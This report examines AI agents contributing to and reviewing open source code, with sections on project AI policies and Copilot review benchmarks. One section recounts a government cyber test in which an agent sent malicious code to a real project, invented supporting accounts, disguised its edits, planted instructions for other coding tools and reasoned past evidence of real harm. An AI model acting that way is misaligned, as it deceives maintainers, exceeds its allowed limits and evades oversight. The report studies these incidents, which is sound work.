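The case also revived an old argument about two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Daniel Berrangé, a Fedora developer, pointed out that the project had discussed making it compulsory after the xz attack, but had only said that the packagers with the widest access "should" use it. Michael Catanzaro, another developer, agreed that anyone who took over a packager's account could send malware more or less directly to users, but he thought Fedora's login tools weren't ready. Williamson replied that people had been waiting for better tools for years, and that Fedora should require a second factor even if the experience was bad.

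Such a rule might not have prevented this. Another developer noted that the agent had acted on Fedora's bug tracker and on GitHub, which both use separate accounts from Fedora's own. Berrangé listed GitHub among the sites that already require a second factor. A second factor also doesn't help if the owner has deliberately given an agent access. It may show that the right person logged in, but the project also needs to know who or what is writing the comments.

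### False supporters in a government test

The code sent to Anaconda was wrong, but nobody has shown that it was malicious. In July 2026, an agent sent malicious code to another project and invented people to support it.

The agent was part of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what advanced AI models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

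AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of the test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a real open source project. Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, reports that the pull request also included a legitimate bug fix, so the maintainer had a good reason to want the change. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, and it created several sock puppets to press one of them to approve the code.

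The maintainer refused. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), he warned the agent about its conduct, and it answered, "I don't think your warning is fair." AISI adds that a member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. After someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

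The unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. The institute noticed it on the last day, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run within an hour, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Until the security team noticed the activity, the main protection against it was the people who happened to receive the agent's requests.

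One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Readers of an account's history usually assume that one person is behind all of it. That assumption was wrong here, and it would also have been wrong in the Fedora case if the owner's explanation is right.

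The agents also tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding tools, which is a different kind of attack from persuading a maintainer. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service and worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

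### How far the test conditions explain it

The worst of the four cases came from a test with safeguards switched off, and the institute acknowledges that its own choices partly enabled what happened. Nobody had told the agents not to use social engineering (manipulating people to get what one wants). In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended limits to solve the challenge. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

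The missing filters don't explain everything either, because they are meant to stop people from using a model for hacking. A model's training is mainly what is supposed to keep it from lying to strangers, and the institute hadn't changed that training. It had seen no need to instruct the models against social engineering, partly because they had been through alignment training, which is meant to make them respect such limits without being told.

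AISI stresses that the models it tested are not commercially available in those configurations. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety filters built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. So a small number of outside users have a model fairly close to the one in the test, though presumably they don't give it an almost impossible task and leave it unsupervised.

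The institute has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in these tests. It is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block a running agent. It has also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had made a reasonable mistake about what was real, the incident would be weaker evidence of how agents are likely to treat maintainers elsewhere. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

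A model working on a long task eventually runs out of room for the record of what it has done, so software replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information to it. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

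After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section telling it outright not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. (They note that such a limit would normally appear in the user's instructions and not in a summary, so a direct order might work better.)

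Asking an agent about its intentions may not reveal what it will do. Mythos 5 could give the right answer and then do the opposite. Several other models showed the same mismatch between answers and actions, although for some of them it depended on how the researchers worded the question.

The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were also poor. For example, the repository contained a file of instructions for Claude, which developers write when they use it as a coding assistant. Mythos 5 often took this file as a sign that the maintainer was himself an AI agent. But many human maintainers now have such files, so having one doesn't show whether a maintainer is a human or an AI.

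Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's conclusions seemed to depend on what would let it finish the task. That seems plausible, since random mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Still, much of the evidence comes from the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect how they reached a decision, and the researchers didn't know the details of how Anthropic trained the models.

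### Whether newer models behave better

The same researchers also built 100 simulated security challenges to see how often models would start such an attack on an uninvolved party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. The rate was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

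These figures look encouraging for Anthropic's later models, but the replays of the original incident were less so. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never or never tried to deliver malicious code in the new challenges, but both frequently continued Mythos 5's attack when the researchers placed them in the middle of it. Of the seven models in the replays, only Opus 5.5 did not. An agent that wouldn't start an attack may therefore still continue one it finds in its own notes. This is worrying because agents can pick up accounts and instructions that earlier agents left behind.

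The low rates are also hard to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason and treat a real maintainer differently. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of the runs, and the later Anthropic models did so far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the training.

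Models seem to be growing more aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for how often a model inwardly treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a choice. This happened in 32% of audited transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model in the comparison. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the models would have behaved if they hadn't thought they were being tested, which a maintainer would need to know.

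GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, but it attacked in about a third of runs anyway. It could behave better or worse on the real internet.

The models also stopped for different reasons. Opus 5 and the later Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5 stopped, it was mainly because it hit a practical obstacle, such as failing to get an email address or open a GitHub account. Sign-up checks therefore offer some protection against sock puppets, but a more capable agent might get past them.

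### Refusing without winning the argument

The false accounts in the July test had no write permission in the project, so they could not give a binding approval. They could affect the outcome only by changing the maintainer's mind. The agent at Anaconda also needed a person to merge its change. The access rules worked in both cases, and the outcome depended on whether one person would keep refusing.

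Apparent agreement is weak evidence when accounts are easy to create. Five comments in favour of a change are useful to a maintainer if five people wrote them after trying it, but an agent can write all five. The xz attacker probably used false accounts too, but put in more work, spending more than two years on one project, while the agent in the test made its attempt within four days. The xz attacker succeeded and the agent failed, though, so patience may still matter a good deal.

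A count of merged pull requests has a similar weakness. Each merge shows that a maintainer found one change acceptable, but a hundred small merges don't show what the contributor would do with more access. A maintainer learns more by reading each new change. In July a member of the public also grew suspicious of the code, but that was partly luck, and most pull requests never attract an outside reader. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

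Of the four cases, only the one in Fedora is known to have put bad code into a release, and it may not have involved malice. A maintainer refused the most hostile agent, while another agent wore its reviewer down just by persisting. Maintainers usually can't tell from an account whether its operator is harmless, careless or hostile, or even whether the operator is the same as last month, but they can decide how long to argue. Shambaugh refused the agent's code under a limit that Matplotlib had already set, so he didn't have to show that anything was wrong with the code. The Anaconda maintainer was arguing about whether a fix was correct, and the agent could always produce another answer.

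## What rules have projects written for AI contributors and AI reviewers?

Matplotlib already had a rule about AI contributions when an agent took on a task meant for a beginner, so Shambaugh could refuse the pull request without arguing about the code. Most written rules about AI are very recent. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) tracked 92 files that popular GitHub projects devote entirely to AI policy. The projects created 8 of these files in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and have already revised about half of the 92.

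For their main survey, the researchers searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories and found AI policies in 245. They added 36 from well-known projects and organisations, then classified all 281 by hand. About 83% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 15% forbid it. Two thirds require a lot of human involvement, which usually means the contributor must have reviewed and tested the code and be able to explain it. Just under half require disclosure.

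These percentages cover only projects that have a policy. The search found no policy in about seven out of eight of the popular repositories, although it would have missed rules that a project keeps only on its own website.

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI-assisted contributions. Hora and colleagues take the rise to 83% in their later study as a sign that projects aren't becoming more restrictive. That comparison is weak because the earlier study counted policies that discourage AI, while the later one counted only those that forbid it. The later sample also includes rules from instruction files for coding agents, and projects that welcome agents are more likely to have such files.

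In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied why projects choose the rules they do. They found 37 projects with explicit AI rules among the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub, then followed links from those to 30 more. Of the 67 projects, 40 accept AI-assisted work under special conditions such as disclosure. Another 14 hold that some AI output shouldn't enter the project at all, and 13 apply their ordinary quality rules whatever tool the contributor used.

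Yang and colleagues warn against using these counts to estimate how common each approach is. Banning and permitting also overlap, because 43% of the projects that accept AI on conditions still ban some contributions, such as fully generated pull requests or unverified security reports.

### Bans

QEMU, which emulates computers in software, had one of the clearest bans on AI-generated contributions when Yang and colleagues checked in February 2026. Its maintainers would decline any contribution "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". They say the law has not settled the copyright and licence status of such output. A contributor who signs off a patch certifies that they have the right to submit it, which is hard to do honestly if the code's ownership is unclear.

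The NetBSD operating system project presumes AI-generated code is "tainted" and requires written approval from its core team before anyone commits it. QEMU's policy also allows exceptions. The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, adopted its restriction in April 2024, well before most projects had any AI policy. Rahman and colleagues still cited all three restrictions in October 2026.

Other bans have little to do with copyright. Immich, a photo storage application, asks people not to open AI-generated pull requests because the code tends to need so much back-and-forth. The programming language Zig refuses AI-generated prose as well as code. Its maintainers complained that a GitHub tool turned people's simple explanations of bugs into long reports containing false information. Zig has since moved to another hosting site, Codeberg, where it expected fewer violations of its ban.

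These reasons affect how long the bans are likely to last. Better models could remove Immich's objection without affecting QEMU's, while a clear court ruling could do the opposite. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, found that policies also try to preserve accountability, meaningful discussion during review, and newcomers' chances to learn, concerns that neither better code nor a court ruling would settle.

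### Conditions for using AI

The most common requirement is a human in the loop, meaning that a person has read and understood whatever an AI tool submits and takes responsibility for it. The Python package manager uv requires this and does not allow autonomous agents. CloudNativePG, which runs databases on Kubernetes, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer. Only nine of the 281 policies explicitly set a lower standard. One of them, for the browser extension Gemini Voyager, lets people submit code without fully understanding every line.

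Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents remain largely forbidden, but they counted only 26 explicit prohibitions. The conclusion is still reasonable if the many policies that require a person to understand the work also count as prohibitions, since an unattended agent can't meet that requirement.

Projects agree much less about disclosure. Most projects that specify where to disclose AI use want it in the pull request's description, but some want it in the commit message. RustPython asks for an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model, and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents commonly add. Apache Kafka, a system for moving streams of data, accepts either "Co-Authored-By" or "Generated-by". Requests, a Python library, requires contributors to remove any line that lists an AI as co-author.

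Many policies are also vague about how much AI use requires disclosure, using terms like "significant" or "substantial" without defining them. Godot, the game engine that turned down de Icaza's fix, is more precise than most and presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial. Kornia, a computer vision library, asks contributors to label their work as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It says that the last two overlap and promises not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong one.

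Some projects accept AI-assisted contributions on the same terms as any others. The database ClickHouse tells contributors that AI is a normal tool, like a keyboard, and that they needn't mention using it. curl applies the same quality and licensing obligations with or without AI. Such terms can still be demanding, as curl's roughly 200 automated jobs show.

### LLVM's policy

LLVM is a collection of software for building compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run. *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that LLVM's developers needed a policy because they had seen more and more AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025. People had always sent nuisance contributions, but the project had previously managed without a formal rule against them.

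LLVM lets people use any tools they like, provided they read and review everything an AI generates before asking anyone else to. They must be able to answer questions about their work and must label it if it contains a substantial amount of generated content. They should also be confident that it is worth a reviewer's time. Under what LLVM calls its golden rule, the project should gain more from a change than its reviewers spend on it.

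The policy contrasts this with the past, when maintainers often reviewed whatever arrived because posting a change suggested that the contributor might want to stay. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the contribution is worth.

The rule covers code, design proposals, bug reports, security reports and comments on pull requests, so it applies to reviewers too. A reviewer who pastes in an AI tool's criticism without reading it breaks the same rule as a contributor who submits code they haven't read.

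LLVM also bars agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, and gives GitHub's @claude agent as an example. Automated review tools may not publish comments that nobody has checked, though people may opt in to a review tool that keeps a human in the loop. The policy doesn't discuss AI approvals separately, but the ban presumably also covers an agent that approves a change by itself.

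LLVM wants to keep issues labelled "good first issue" for newcomers, as Matplotlib did when it refused an agent. LLVM's rule also covers people, who may not use AI tools to write the fix even if they are experienced and check the result.

A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy pastes in a standard reply asking the author to justify the contribution's value. Maintainers can then label it "extractive" so that other reviewers know to give it lower priority. If the author doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the conversation.

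LLVM has made one exception so far, for a bot that uses AI to help maintain the files for Bazel, a tool for building software. While the policy was still a draft, Kant (2025) pointed to QEMU's section on exceptions and suggested something similar in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*. Under the final policy, LLVM considers each exception on its merits. This seems sensible, since a bot with one narrow job that the project has agreed to is much more like the old dependency updaters than like a stranger's agent.

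### Objections from both sides

LLVM's developers argued about the policy for nearly two years. In *Negotiating AI in Open Source Software Communities*, Savva (2026) analysed 195 replies in four forum threads from May 2024 to February 2026. The most common themes were accountability and the protection of reviewers' time, with 26 replies each. Copyright and licensing came up much less often, mainly in the first two threads. This difference helps explain why LLVM adopted a rule about effort and understanding while QEMU had a ban.

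Some wanted a stricter rule. One senior member called for a complete ban, arguing that AI had already taken up too much of reviewers' limited time. A participant in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, the thread on the final draft, pointed out that LLVM had long discouraged bulk automated changes, even simple scripted text replacements, unless the community had approved them first. On this view, AI-generated changes needed the same approval, and letting people submit them freely departed from LLVM's custom.

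Another participant in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* objected that the policy effectively excluded non-programmers who wanted to contribute with AI, and said its supporters had to show why this was necessary. A contributor in Savva's study who couldn't program asked whether people like them were a burden or a potential asset. They later proposed measurable quality criteria because they feared maintainers' subjective judgments would exclude them.

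The reply was that LLVM produces the code running on most of the world's computers, so quality has to come first. That's a strong argument against merging code its author can't explain, but it's less decisive about whether such a person could learn through review. One participant said, "Ownership is the outcome of a successful collaborative journey." But somebody has to guide the contributor, and LLVM's reviewers were already short of time.

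The first draft limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests, according to It's FOSS. A line limit is objective and easy to check. The final policy recommends that newcomers start small and lets maintainers judge whether a contribution is worth reviewing. This is more flexible, but it leaves newcomers less sure what the project will accept.

The most practical objection in Savva's study was that the policy might save little work. One participant suspected that checking whether a pull request meets the standard often takes nearly as much effort as a full review. LLVM's standard reply helps with the obvious cases, but it can't help much with plausible code from someone who may not understand it.

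### Who counts as an author?

Like LLVM, Kubernetes insists that a person be responsible for every change, since somebody has to understand the change and fix it if it breaks. But its rules for crediting AI are very different. Under the rules in Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI*, contributors must disclose AI use in the pull request's description, but they may not list an AI as a co-author, let it sign a commit, or add an "assisted-by" line.

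The project enforces part of this automatically. Its contributor licence check now covers co-authors as well as the main author. An AI agent can't sign the licence agreement, so the check fails if one is named as co-author, which shows reviewers that the change isn't ready to merge.

Kubernetes also expects contributors to answer reviewers themselves. Maintainers will close a pull request if the contributor can't personally explain code that AI helped them write.

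Contributors to CPython, the main version of the Python language, don't have to disclose AI use in a pull request's description, though maintainers appreciate it. Maintainers may close unproductive AI-generated issues and pull requests, and may block people who keep sending them. Mypy, a type checker in the same GitHub organisation, is stricter with new contributors and closes their pull requests if they are mostly AI-generated with little human input.

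Scientific Python, a community of projects that make scientific software, offers maintainers three template policies. The most permissive accepts AI-assisted work on the same terms as other work if the contributor discloses the use of AI, understands every line and replies to reviewers personally. A stricter one also requires that a maintainer agree to the change beforehand. The strictest, for projects with little time for review, rejects unsolicited AI-generated pull requests but lets maintainers consider disclosed, fully reviewed fixes case by case.

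Even the most welcoming template bars fully autonomous agents from opening issues or pull requests. All three templates allow people to use AI for translation and grammar. Without that exception, a ban on AI-written comments could silence contributors who don't write English well. Like Kubernetes, all three allow only humans to be co-authors, but they support the kind of "Assisted-by" line that Kubernetes forbids and the Linux kernel uses.

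Both positions on credit keep responsibility with a person, so much of the disagreement is about record-keeping. Scientific Python argues for naming the model because a reviewer can then use a different kind of model to help check the work. The pull request's description can also name the model, but a line in the commit message stays with the code if the project moves to another host.

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) found that rules also varied across six organisations, including LLVM, Matplotlib and the Apache Software Foundation. Some prohibited autonomous agents, some asked only for disclosure, and others dealt only with licensing.

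### Few rules for AI reviewers

Projects have written far more about AI that submits code than about AI that reviews it. Hora and colleagues found that 98% of policies address code contributions. They group AI reviewing with comments and discussions under communication, which only 42% of policies address. Those policies are twice as likely to forbid AI for communication as to permit it. None of the 12 strategies that Yang and colleagues identified is specifically about AI reviewers.

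Projects may be starting to write rules about AI-generated reviews. Of the 31 policy revisions that came with a clear explanation, two were about such reviews. DSPy, a library for building AI programs, now tells people not to submit reviews from fully autonomous agents. Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through software, describes code review as "a discussion between people, not bots".

According to Scientific Python, Fedora lets reviewers use AI to assist them but not to decide whether to accept a change. This leaves more room for AI comments than LLVM's rule, which also restricts unchecked AI feedback.

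Kubernetes first wrote down a process for adopting AI review tools, which includes finding maintainers willing to test them. In mid-2026 it began using CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, in a few projects. Contributors can get a quick check from it without waiting for a maintainer. One of the projects, agent-sandbox, adds a label to pull requests with AI comments that still need attention.

So contributors to that project may have to deal with comments no person wrote, while the policy requires their replies to reviewers to come from a person. The difference is partly justified, because the maintainers chose the tool and can adjust it or switch it off, but have no control over a stranger's agent. Still, contributors now have to spend time on the tool's mistakes, and LLVM's rule would have required somebody to check its comments first.

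Gao and colleagues audited 50 GitHub repositories. Many had scattered rules about AI, but none had a project-wide arrangement for what evidence an AI-assisted change needs, who checks it, and who makes the final decision.

### Enforcing rules when people hide their AI use

Most of these rules depend on honesty. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes generated code as virtually impossible to distinguish from code that a person wrote, so maintainers can't find undisclosed AI use by reading the code. In a sample of more than 250,000 repositories, the study found 1,292 places where developers mentioned using AI, all in 156 repositories. This doesn't measure dishonesty, because many developers had no duty to mention it.

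One participant in LLVM's debate said it was awkward to have to ask contributors whether they had written something themselves, with no realistic way to check. Another worried that the rules might reward dishonesty. That worry seems justified, because a newcomer who discloses AI use may face a harder review than one who hides it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, only 17% of respondents would treat a newcomer's pull request like any other if they suspected it was a one-off AI submission. Most would ask for something extra, often that the newcomer show they understood the change.

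Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, tries to change this incentive. It promises no penalty for using AI, which encourages contributors to disclose it, but it rejects pull requests when maintainers suspect undisclosed use. Rejecting on suspicion is riskier because some people who wrote their own code will be wrongly suspected.

Kubernetes' licence check relies on recorded AI use rather than guesswork. It blocks a contributor whose agent added itself as co-author, unless the contributor deleted that line. The check therefore enforces the rule about credit well, but it is a poor way to find undisclosed AI use.

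Some projects address agents directly. In its instructions for agents, the llama.cpp project, whose software runs AI models on ordinary computers, tells any fully autonomous agent to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. Adding such an instruction takes almost no effort, and it may stop an agent that follows it even if the agent's operator never read the rules, but it doesn't protect against an agent that ignores it.

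Rules about what contributors can demonstrate are easier to enforce, because a maintainer doesn't need to know how they wrote the code. In their standard reply, LLVM maintainers ask why a change is valuable, which is a fair question for any contributor. But an agent can write the answer, as the Anaconda maintainer discovered.

Evidence that a reviewer can check independently is better. A third of the 171 people who proposed a rule in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted evidence suited to the type of change. One respondent would require a database migration to include a note on how to undo it. LLVM praises a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool for checking compiler optimisations. If the proof is sound, it doesn't matter who or what produced it. But such evidence can't show that the project wants the change, and many changes have no equivalent of a proof.

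### Do the policies work?

There is little direct evidence so far on whether these rules work. Yang and colleagues did not test the rules they studied, and they say little is known about how many people comply with disclosure rules. Rahman and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, *Making AI visible, not vanished*, which found that AI policies were associated with more disclosure, richer interaction during review, and differences in code quality.

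The link between policies and disclosure is the least surprising, since many policies require disclosure, but it's still useful to know because contributors could have ignored the requirement. The other associations are harder to interpret. A project may write a policy when its maintainers start paying closer attention to AI contributions, and that attention could change the reviews on its own. More disclosure also makes AI use easier to see, so the AI-assisted work identified before and after a policy may come from different groups of contributors.

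Gao and colleagues ran an experiment on a more structured kind of rule. They designed a file in which a project lists its risk categories and the evidence each one requires, and contributors prepare their evidence to match. With this material, reviewers identified a change's risk category correctly in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without it. They also found the material more helpful. But only 15 people took part, and the result mainly concerns whether reviewers could tell how the project's rules classified a change, not whether they made better decisions about what to merge.

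Kubernetes wrote its policy because discussions of pull requests kept turning into arguments about AI. A written rule can help with that even if nobody can detect undisclosed AI use, because maintainers can point to the rule and return to discussing the code. This doesn't always work, though. Savva describes how LLVM's developers argued in public over a merged change whose author hadn't disclosed using AI. One accused the project's maintainers of ignoring the policy, another saw no violation, and some thought the policy's wording on disclosure was too unclear to settle the matter.

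## How well do AI reviewers review?

An AI reviewer such as CodeRabbit, which Kubernetes is trying out, helps a project only if it finds real problems and most of its comments are worth reading. Maintainers still have to catch the bugs it misses, and contributors have to work out that nothing is wrong when it raises a false alarm.

GitHub Copilot code review is one of the most widely used AI reviewers. It has done at least 60 million reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and GitHub has described in some detail how it works.

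### From request to comments

A Copilot review starts when someone requests it, or automatically if the project is set up that way. People can choose how thorough the review is. GitHub (2026) recommends the Lite level for straightforward changes and Balanced for complex or security-sensitive code. In November 2026 it added a more thorough level, Max, and a setting that matches the depth of the review to each pull request.

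Copilot then looks beyond the changed lines, because a bug may only be visible in how other files use the changed code. It gathers related code, the directory structure and references from the rest of the project, according to GitHub (2025). Since June 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for AI tools, so that its comments reflect the project's conventions, according to GitHub (2026). In September it gained more command-line tools for checking the code under review, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026).

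Next, several AI reviewers examine the change separately, with the same instructions and tools, and each drafts a list of possible problems. Copilot merges the duplicates, removes the lowest-confidence findings, and attaches the rest to the relevant lines as comments, often with replacement code that the author can apply. It also posts an overview, which, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), puts the findings at the top, lists any files Copilot didn't review, and can include an assessment of whether to approve the change.

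When Copilot reviews a newer version of a change, it marks its earlier comments as resolved if the new code addresses them. This saves people from resolving those comments by hand, but it also means that the system that raised an objection decides whether the author has met it.

### Combining several reviewers

GitHub explained the filtering in a post of 30 November, *More agents, fewer blind spots*, which Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting a particular bug, the chance that at least one spots it is 84% with two independent reviewers and 94% with three. In general, if each reviewer's chance is p, the chance that at least one of n independent reviewers spots the bug is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

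GitHub saw diminishing returns after the third run of the same model. Each model has blind spots that running it again doesn't remove. Max therefore uses eight reviewers built on three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

More reviewers also produce more false alarms. In an example from GitHub, three reviewers check a change to a program that keeps temporary copies of product data. The change has two bugs. It gives the copies' lifetime in the wrong unit, and it leaves the old name in the copy when somebody renames a product. All three reviewers spot the wrong unit, and two spot the old name. One reviewer also wrongly warns that a missing product will crash the program, when another file already handles that case.

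Lite deals with this by voting. It posts a finding only if enough reviewers reported it. In the example, requiring two votes removes the false alarm and keeps both bugs, while requiring three loses one bug. Balanced and Max instead have another AI model check the findings. That model can open the other file, see that the program already handles missing products, and drop the warning. GitHub found that checking gave better results than voting, but it takes longer and costs more.

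Voting also weakens the argument for having many reviewers, because the formula assumes that a bug is reported if any one reviewer finds it. GitHub doesn't give Lite's threshold, but suppose that two of its four reviewers have to agree. If each reviewer spots a bug 60% of the time, the group would report it 82% of the time. If each spots a subtler bug 20% of the time, the group would report it only 18% of the time, slightly less often than one reviewer working alone. Voting works well for fairly obvious bugs, but a maintainer probably needs more help with the subtle ones.

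### GitHub's own results

GitHub's post gives results for all three levels from tests in September and October 2026:

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that were real issues | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Known issues that Copilot found | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Findings per review | 1.24 | 1.14 | 2.01 |
| Critical findings that developers fixed | 60% | 70% | 76% |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
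| Median time in minutes | 3.8 | 3.9 | 12.4 |

These results are fairly good for a tool that leaves one or two comments and finishes within minutes. Most of the comments are right, and developers fix most of the problems that GitHub classes as critical. But even Max, at about $8 a review, misses a third of the known issues, so a review without comments is weak evidence that the code is sound.

Paying for Balanced seems to mainly reduce false alarms rather than find more issues. Multiplying the findings per review by the share that were real gives about 0.86 real issues per review for both Lite and Balanced, and about 1.5 for Max. The equal result for Lite and Balanced doesn't quite fit with Balanced's higher share of known issues found, so the two levels may have reviewed somewhat different code. Max certainly reviewed different code, because GitHub tested it on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub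 and Microsoft, while the tests of Lite and Balanced involved 1.4 million pull requests, including some from outside.

The share of known issues found is also probably too high. GitHub estimates it by comparing Copilot's findings with problems that people or other AI agents raised, so a bug that everybody missed doesn't count. An AI agent assigns the severity of each finding and decides whether developers fixed it.

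GitHub used a benchmark to develop the three levels. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes the benchmark as using representative GitHub pull requests and drawing its list of real problems from several sources. It contains 219 proposed changes from open source projects, according to *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026). At $3 per review, the best single-model setup found 61.3% of the critical bugs, and the best combination of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 found 66.2%.

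This comparison slightly favours the mixture, though it makes sense that different models would miss different bugs. GitHub picked the best setup at each price, and its mixtures could include single-model setups, so the best mixture could never do worse than the best single-model setup. With only 219 changes, luck may also account for part of the gap of 4.9 percentage points.

An outside benchmark, *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), gave much lower figures earlier in the year. It tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests, and they detected 15–31% of the issues people had flagged. Newer models have since replaced those eight, which saw only the changed lines in this test, while Copilot can read the rest of the project. The two benchmarks also use different lists of issues, and GitHub's figures count only critical bugs, so the difference between 31% and 66.2% doesn't measure how much AI reviewers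 have improved.

### Which comments developers use

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviewers with human reviewers across 300 open source projects. The researchers collected 278,790 conversations from 2022 to November 2025, each attached to a block of changed code. They identified 16 AI review tools and counted each one only from the date it gained agentic abilities, such as planning a review and using development tools.

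When reviewers suggested specific replacement code, developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI tools. A suggestion counted as adopted only if it brought the code closer to what the reviewer proposed and the change survived until the pull request was merged. The gap was almost as wide for suggestions about defects alone, at 53.7% for people and 16.7% for AI tools.

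Developers adopted a smaller share of the AI tools' suggestions than of people's, but about the same number, roughly 14,600 of 88,011 from AI and 14,500 of 25,673 from people. By this count the AI tools were as useful as people, but developers also had to deal with more than 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt, compared with about 11,000 from people. Adopted AI suggestions also tended to make the code longer and more complex than adopted suggestions from people did.

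Part of the gap probably arises because people often let trivial flaws go, especially near the end of a long review, whereas a tool that comments on every pull request doesn't get tired. GitHub's newer filters are meant to make Copilot more selective. In March 2026, GitHub announced a redesign in *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* and said it would reduce noise. All the Copilot comments in this study predate that redesign, so the 16.6% describes older tools and shouldn't be compared with GitHub's recent figures for how often developers fix what Copilot finds.

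What reviewers comment on may change more slowly. More than 95% of the AI comments suggested improvements to the code or pointed out defects. People often did both too, but in 31% of their comments on human-written code they were trying to understand the change, as in "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" People shared knowledge in another 4–6% of their comments, such as where to find an existing example in the project. Developers adopted 76% of the code suggestions that came with this kind of explanation, the highest rate of any category. The AI tools made too few such suggestions for Zhong and colleagues to calculate a rate.

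The AI tools seldom asked questions. In 88% of their comments on human-written code, they criticised something and proposed a fix without asking anything, compared with 31% of people's comments. Around 86% of the conversations they started ended after their first comment. Developers may still have acted on some of these comments, because an author can fix a bug without replying. But a maintainer who asks why a change is needed may learn that it isn't, and also whether the author understands it.

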